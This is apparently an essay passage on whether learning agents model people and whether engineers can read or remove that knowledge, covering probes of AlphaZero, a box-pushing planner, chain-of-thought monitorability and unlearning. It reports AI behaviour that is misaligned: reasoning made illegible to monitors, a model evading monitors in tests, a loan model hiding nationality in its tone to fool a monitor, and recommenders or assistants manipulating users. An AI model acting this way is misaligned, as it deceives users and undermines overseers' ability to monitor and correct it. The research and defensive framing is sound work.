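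The network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which is information about another player, but only about what the rules allow that player to do. Probes did poorly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues add that even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation. It may have found something that usually accompanies the concept, just as a probe for discouragement can find a category that includes colds.

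A probe's mistakes can reveal this kind of mismatch. When predicting Stockfish's score, the probe was too favourable to White in twelve of its worst errors, and in all twelve positions White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such captures to a later stage of its calculation, while AlphaZero's network seems to allow for them immediately. Similarly, if the engineers with the 80% probe looked at the 40 evenings it got wrong, they would find that the user had a cold on every one.

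### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has thought of. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that had no labels. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose in a position and several it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity such that

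v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity in the chosen line and z⁻ is the activity in a rejected one. Of all the directions that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest weights. If AlphaZero chose the line because it had more of something, v should represent that something.

This produced many candidates. The researchers kept those that they could teach by example to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6%. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because the activity from human games could account for them too well. About 17 in every thousand survived. Many of the other 98% were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so their removal doesn't mean that people could never understand them.

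Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These results are encouraging but weak. Each player saw only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement was just one more correct answer. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that skipped the lessons. For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

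Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn a concept that has no name. Schut and colleagues need a paragraph to describe one such concept, which combines better placement of one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. An engineer could show a psychologist fifty evenings on which the health assistant's unnamed category was active and ask what they have in common. The psychologist's job would be harder than the grandmasters', because a chess position contains everything relevant to the next move, while the record of an evening may leave out the argument that put the user in a bad mood.

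### Plans in a puzzle solver

The agent that pushes boxes around a puzzle, whose plans researchers altered to change its route, is also one of the most readable products of reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes with only 160 adjustable numbers. Each probe uses the agent's internal activity for one square of the board to decode whether the agent will step onto that square, and from which direction, or push a box off it. Together, the results map the agent's plan before it moves.

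The agent passes each observation through its layers three times before acting. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra passes, the decoded plans became more accurate. In the maps, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. The researchers could recognise this method because computer scientists already knew it as bidirectional search, although planning programs in reinforcement learning don't usually work this way.

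They also had a big advantage in knowing where to look. The network keeps the layout of the 8 × 8 board, so it was natural to guess that it would store its plans square by square. An engineer has no such guide to where a network might store a person's mood. The researchers who read a cooking partner's speed from an agent's memory had a different advantage, since they had set the speeds themselves. Knowledge learned from experience still seems decodable, at least in small networks, but in all these cases the researchers knew what to look for.

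### When written reasoning becomes hard to read

Agents that start as language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which may make their models of people easier to read. But reinforcement learning usually rewards only the result, so if garbled reasoning leads to the right answer as often as clear reasoning, the reward doesn't favour clear reasoning.

The DeepSeek report that Silver and Sutton cite describes an early example of reasoning that is hard to read. A model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to follow. Its developers later added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 models and found that many wrote passages neither people nor AI monitors could follow,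 then gave clear final answers. Accuracy fell by 53% when he made a model rely only on the readable parts, so the unreadable passages seem to help the model reach its answer. However, when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more likely to succeed.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a similar problem in its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company on "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability is roughly how well someone can tell what the model is doing by reading its reasoning. Astra scored significantly lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of output. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

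OpenAI says Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to try. It found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. A looped model can do more of its work between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning.

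Reasoning that a model doesn't write down can sometimes still be read. The box-pushing agent also loops, and researchers could use probes to follow its plan from one pass to the next. But that agent is tiny compared with Astra, and its plans were only about boxes on a board.

This evidence shows that an agent can begin with human language and still drift away from stating its reasoning clearly. An agent that starts from text may therefore lose some of its advantage in legibility as it learns from experience. However, none of the evidence is about what the models knew about people.

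### Do different learners end up with the same concepts?

The case against the worry is that discouragement is a real pattern in people, not just a word, and it makes them reply briefly, sleep badly and skip their runs. An agent that learns to predict all of these might discover the pattern by itself, as AlphaZero discovered threats of checkmate.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that as networks improve, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, whether they learned from pictures or text, because they are all modelling the same world. McGrath and colleagues reason similarly. Earlier networks with recognisable concepts had all learned from human data, which might have explained why their concepts resembled human ones. AlphaZero had not, so McGrath and colleagues think researchers will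 probably find such concepts in other systems too.

This argument is more convincing for agents with many different jobs. The health assistant treated colds and discouragement alike because it only had to decide when to send reminders. If it also had to decide when to recommend seeing a doctor, it would lose reward by failing to tell them apart. People presumably developed their vocabulary for minds because they needed to do many different things with one another, so an agent that has to comfort, teach and negotiate may need similar distinctions.

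But the evidence for convergence is limited. Huh and colleagues measured what share of an item's closest neighbours in one network were also its closest neighbours in another. Even the most similar pairs of vision and language models shared only about 16%, and they leave open whether this is a lot or a little. They also accept that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares small networks that draw the same picture but were produced in different ways. Some came from a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and bred new ones from them. Others were trained conventionally to copy the finished image. In one network from the website, changing a single weight opened and closed a skull's mouth. Similar changes to the conventionally trained version mostly distorted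 the picture. These networks are far simpler than any agent, but they show that identical outputs don't guarantee similar concepts inside. Two assistants could therefore predict a user equally well, even though an engineer might find a recognisable representation of her mood in only one of them.

### Predictions without explanations

There is a way to learn what an agent expects without looking inside it. As Richens and colleagues proved, a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal its predictions, however it learned them. For the health assistant, the result might look like this:

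| The user's evening | Chance of a run after a blunt message | Chance of a run after a gentle message |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies, fast pulse | 10% | 45% |
| Long replies, normal pulse | 60% | 55% |

An engineer could see from such a table that the assistant expects bluntness to fail on some evenings. With the right test goals, the engineer could also find out whether the assistant expects the user to complain less if it leaves the bad nights out of her sleep report.

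But the table doesn't explain why bluntness fails. Short replies and a fast pulse could mean that the user is discouraged, ill or annoyed with the assistant. An explanation would identify one fact behind many entries and predict which of them would change if that fact changed. For example, switching the assistant off for a week might help if she were annoyed with it, but would make no difference if she had a cold. The chimpanzee experiments had the same problem.

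The engineers also have to choose the table's categories. Listing every combination of pulse, sleep and wording would make the table far too long to read, but if they group evenings to shorten it, they may put together evenings that the assistant treats differently. To choose good groups, they would need to know which distinctions the assistant makes, which is what they were trying to find out.

### A fair comparison

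None of these studies directly compares learning from text with learning from experience. The chatbot and AlphaZero learned from different sources of data, but they also differ in architecture, size and task, and only the chatbot's task involves people. A better test would train the same architecture on text about a group of people and, separately, on experience with them.

The kitchen game *Overcooked* would be a reasonable setting. People would play thousands of games and afterwards write down what they thought they and their partners were doing. Researchers would then train four networks that start from identical random weights:

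- The *player* learns by reinforcement learning alongside people and never sees a word.
- The *reader* learns to predict the written accounts, then gets just enough practice to play.
- The *censored reader* does the same, but with accounts from which the researchers have removed every word for wants, beliefs and feelings.
- The *hybrid* learns from the full accounts and then gets as much reinforcement learning as the player.

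The researchers would give some of the people private goals and keep information from others. One might want tomato soup, while another might not know that someone has moved the plates. A few would follow a rule that has no name, such as avoiding the left-hand pot whenever exactly two onions are on the counter. The networks should be compared at points in training where they predict people's moves equally well. Otherwise, one might look easier to read just because it had learned more.

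Researchers could use small probes, with the same controls that McGrath and colleagues used, to test whether each secret can be decoded. To test whether human concepts can express a network's own categories, they could extract some of those categories without labels, show inspectors examples, and count how many examples the inspectors need to sort new cases correctly. To test whether the information can be put into statements, they could attach the same small language component to every network, train it to report which soup a person wants, and see whether it can also report who knows about the plates. They should also alter each piece of information inside the network and check that both its play and its reports change.

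If probes worked equally well on the player and the reader, but inspectors needed many more examples to understand the player's categories, that would suggest that learning from experience makes the categories harder to name without making the information harder to extract. If the censored reader turned out to be as hard to understand as the player, the likely reason would be that both lack words for minds. The hybrid would show whether reinforcement learning weakens concepts learned from text. Repeating the experiment with a wider range of jobs would test whether broader goals lead the player to form more human categories.

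The main obstacle to the experiment is the number of games people would have to play. Replacing them with a language model would be much cheaper, but it would spoil the experiment because the model's behaviour would already reflect the human vocabulary for minds. Even a network that never saw a word could pick up that vocabulary's distinctions by playing with the model.

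## Can an agent be kept from modelling the people around it?

If engineers can't reliably read what an agent knows about people, they might prefer to make sure it knows very little. They can hide people from the agent, change what earns it reward, or remove knowledge from its network. Some of these methods aim to stop the agent from predicting people, so that a linen robot, for example, couldn't tell when the hospital's cleaner will step aside. Others remove only the incentive to influence people, so the robot could still tell when she will step aside but would gain nothing by making her do it.

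### Hiding people from the agent

Withholding data works well for an agent with few inputs. A cooling controller that never receives anyone's calendar can't learn which days a particular accountant comes in. Withholding data works less well for an agent that shares a space with people. The "blind" cooking agents, for example, adapted to partners they couldn't see.

Suppose the hospital's engineers add software to blank out every human figure in the linen robot's camera image. The robot can still see the trolley move, wet patches appear and doors open, and a moving blank is a good sign of a person. It will probably still learn when the corridor fills up and which side the cleaner mops first. But it can't see which way she is facing, so it would struggle to learn even a simple rule about what she has seen. Hiding data may therefore do more to stop an agent from attributing mental states to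 people than to stop it from forming cruder models of them.

People also leave traces of what they want. In the work of Shah and colleagues, for example, a robot could infer people's wishes from an unbroken vase. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) suggests that agents implicitly learn the preferences of people in their environment, though it leaves more complex environments for later work. A model can also combine scattered traces. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a language model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris from hints spread across its training data, even though no single document gave the answer.

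In a 2021 post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI so that it would learn to answer questions honestly. If people train an AI by rewarding the answers they think are right, it might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a human would say. Both earn the same reward until people are wrong about something, and Christiano worried that predicting people might be easier to learn. An AI that knew too little about people to predict their answers might have to answer honestly instead.

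Christiano thought this probably wasn't a good solution. The things people make reveal how they think, so an AI would still get some information about them, and one that used it could do better in training than an honest one. Training an AI to answer people's questions also shows it how they see the world. He disliked relying on a fixed set of facts to stay hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. He called this "security through obscurity" and preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans.

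Developers can also leave text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining data. The filtered models resisted relearning the material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

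However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it came from a prompt or a search tool. This is a big problem for applying the method to knowledge of people, because an agent that works with people receives information about them all day. The filter would also have to remove far more than 8% of the data, because most writing is about people in some way and all of it shows how its authors think.

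### Cutting the path through a person's opinions

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, change the agent's objective and leave its observations alone. They call part of the environment, such as a user's political opinions, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Their method trains the agent on an objective that counts only the effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate part.

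Take again the user who clicks on 30% of varied videos, and whose click rate for political ones rises from 20% to 50% after ten days. Let T(a) be the tastes she has on a given day if the system keeps showing videos of type a. The ordinary reward over thirty days, with one video a day, is

R(a) = Σ P(click | a, T(a))

The path-specific version replaces her actual tastes with those she would have had under some default d, which here means varied videos:

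R*(a) = Σ P(click | a, T(d))

| What the system shows | Ordinary reward | Reward with the path cut |
|---|---|---|
| Varied videos | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | 30 × 0.3 = 9 |
| Political videos | 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.5 = 12 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 |

Cutting the path makes varied videos the better choice. T(d) stays the same whatever the system shows, so the system gains nothing by changing her tastes.

But T(d) is a forecast about a person, and the designers have to make it. Suppose they wrongly predict that she will develop a taste for political videos after ten days whatever she watches. Political videos then score 12 again, and the system shows them. This changes her tastes, even though the system has no incentive to change them. The method therefore needs a fairly accurate human model, even if that model is in the designers' training software rather than in the agent.

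Farquhar and his co-authors suggest basing the forecast on a trusted default policy, on a rule for how opinions usually drift, or on the assumption that they don't change. Beyond one step ahead, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific reward, because it depends on how the user would respond to a month of political videos if the videos hadn't changed her tastes, and nobody can observe that.

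They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, the recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive to influence people therefore keeps them safe only if their opinions can withstand unintended influence.

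Another of their examples shows how much ability the agent keeps. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. If the agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, it earns 10. The long way round earns 1. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because its objective treats the person as still standing on the path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent notices and takes the short path. (Nothing in its reward would lead it to help the person out.)

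### Approving one step at a time

Designers can also shorten the agent's planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Its senior author is Rohin Shah, who debated human models with Garrabrant. MONA sets γ, the weight on later rewards, to 0 and trains the agent on

r + A

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's judgement, before the results are known, of how useful the action will be in future.

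Suppose the health assistant tells its user that tiredness is a sign of progress, and she therefore reports the next week that she is pleased to feel tired. Ordinary training would reinforce the assistant's remark because of that report. MONA would reinforce the remark only if it was approved when the assistant made it, so the later report no longer gives the assistant a reason to mislead her.

In the most relevant of the paper's three experiments, a version of Google's Gemini rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

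With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that her small margin "needs careful consideration". With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its results. Engineers who let one part of a system see people and try to hide them from another part can expect the same problem when a later reward depends on the hidden information.

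MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattery, and the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action. An overseer wouldn't have approved of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant, so an agent trained with MONA is unlikely to discover anything like it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

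In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. The MONA paper concludes that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and not on what happens when the agent carries it out. Such approval is almost exactly what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement and want to replace with grounded rewards, so an agent trained with MONA would give up much of what makes learning from experience attractive.

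MONA also puts human approval back into the reward. An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model, but if its immediate reward includes a person's approval, it benefits from learning what that person approves of. So although MONA removes the incentive to manipulate people over many steps, it gives the agent a reason to predict its overseer. That may do more harm than good by the standards of Kumar and Garrabrant, who worried most about an AI that knows its inspectors.

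### What a missing incentive leaves in place

Both methods leave the agent able to predict people, so their safety depends on whether the designers have found every path that matters. If designers treat a user's political opinions as delicate but forget about her sleep, a recommender may still get more clicks by keeping her awake, since it can already predict what she will find hard to stop watching. An agent with no model of her would have to learn this first, which might give somebody time to notice.

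Removing only the ability to model people doesn't remove the incentive to do so. If reward still depends on how people react, training will favour any change that helps the agent predict or influence them, including changes that restore the ability engineers removed. This matters much more for an agent that keeps learning than for a chatbot with fixed weights.

### Training a network to discard people

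A network can learn to ignore parts of what it observes. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, trained a network f to turn each camera image x into a compact summary. A second component receives the summaries of two images, k steps apart, and guesses the first action the agent took between them. Training reduces

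−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ))

while limiting how much information the summary can hold. To guess whether a robot arm moved left or right, it helps to know where the arm was but not what was on the television behind it, so the summary drops the television. This worked with a real robot arm surrounded by a television, flashing lights and toy birds. In a simulated world of nine mazes, each with its own agent, the summary kept the position of the agent being trained and discarded the other eight mazes.

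This method removes only things that can never interact with the agent. The linen robot could learn to ignore visitors behind a window, but not the cleaner, because driving forward has a different result when she is in the way. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier situation and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Neither assumption is true around people. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that the method can fail even in simpler worlds, for example when their dynamics repeat in a cycle, and proposed a correction.

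Other methods keep whatever information is relevant to the task. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) trained a world model to reconstruct only the image regions that its attention mechanism selected, which left out irrelevant background. A robot trained this way would tend to keep information about people only when it was useful for the task.

Ignoring people can become dangerous if the surroundings change. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) notes that something irrelevant during training may later become critical for safety, and that methods of this kind then often perform worse or fail entirely. If the hospital removed the window, a robot that had learned to ignore the visitors behind it might drive into them.

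### Does erased knowledge stay erased?

If an agent starts as a language model, engineers would have to remove its knowledge of people after pretraining. "Unlearning" usually means training a finished model to do badly on one subject while staying good at others. The main tests of unlearning involve hazardous biology or sets of facts, so they give only indirect evidence about removing knowledge of people.

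Results on removing knowledge from trained models are mostly discouraging. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which further training recovered more than 88% of the removed knowledge. According to *BLUR* (2025), even harmless training on loosely related text can accidentally restore some of it, and more returns when the new text overlaps with what the model was supposed to forget. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a cause of these failures, which suggests that filtering new training data by subject may not be enough to prevent them.

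Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, prepared for removal during training. They set aside a small part of a network for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only those weights. For some of the other text, they switched those weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without them. Unlabelled text could change everything. At the end they set the biology weights to zero. They then measured how much biology text each model needed before it was as good at biology as a model trained normally:

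| How the researchers removed biology | Text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training, with a standard method called RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Setting weights aside and deleting them | 92 million |

The method used about 6% more computation, and the models were small. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the weights set aside for Spanish. A similar effect might help keep an agent from modelling people, since engineers could hardly label every moment of a robot's experience in which a person mattered.

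But even the best result in the table only brings the model down to about the level of one never trained on the subject. Having to find 92 million tokens is an obstacle for someone trying to misuse a model, but an agent that works among people and keeps learning will get the equivalent through its ordinary work, so needing that much data only delays its learning the subject.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports better resistance with a method called JensUn. After further training on unrelated material, the model answered only 3% of questions about the removed facts correctly. In a harder test, the researchers retrained it on two of the five removed topics and asked about the other three. It answered 5% correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. This is good evidence that the facts were not just hidden, but it doesn't show that the model would fail to learn them if it saw them again.

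*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that models that strongly resist relearning can also be substantially worse at learning new tasks. A company might accept this in a finished chatbot, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to learn from experience.

The filtered biology models give another reason to doubt that an agent can be kept from modelling people. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with "circuit breaking", which scrambles a network's internal response to forbidden material. This helped when someone supplied the missing information in a prompt, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who also retrained the model. Even without an attacker, an agent that learns on the job among people receives information about them and is retrained on it every day.

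It is also hard to check that an agent no longer has knowledge of people. A commenter on Christiano's post considers training a system against an adversary that tries to extract the forbidden knowledge from the system's internal activity. This could work for a fact that changes, such as whether the cleaner is in the side room, because engineers can withhold the answer from the adversary and test whether it can recover it. It doesn't work for general facts about people, because the adversary might already know them or learn them during the test, and engineers can't repeat the training in a world where people are different.

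### When an agent has to predict people

For some jobs, engineers shouldn't want these methods to succeed completely. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023) describes a driving agent that separates what it controls from what it doesn't, such as other vehicles, and forecasts both. On a simulated highway with 30 other vehicles, it scored about 60 on average, against about 25 for a method that kept only what the agent could control. The two systems differed in other ways, but the agent's own score fell when the researchers removed its forecasts of the other vehicles. The score mainly rewards distance, with penalties for collisions and steering, so these results are better evidence that prediction helps a car make progress than that it prevents crashes.

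The agent also learned when its own actions would affect other drivers. Without this knowledge, it failed to predict that they would slow down when it changed lanes, and tended to stay behind the vehicle in front. A car needs this knowledge to merge safely in heavy traffic, but could also use it to force its way in.

A rough calculation shows what ignorance would cost around pedestrians. Suppose somebody on the pavement could step into the road 3 metres ahead of a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Even if it reacts instantly, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most

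√(2 × 7 × 3) ≈ 6.5 metres per second,

or about 23 km/h. A car that couldn't predict pedestrians at all would have to pass every one of them this slowly. A car that can tell a person waiting for a bus from one about to cross can slow down mainly for the person who is about to cross.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to decide early whether a system should model people, and then to do it either very well or not at all. A self-driving car on a city street has to model people, but it only needs to predict where they will be over the next few seconds. It can do that without knowing what they approve of or which mistakes they overlook.
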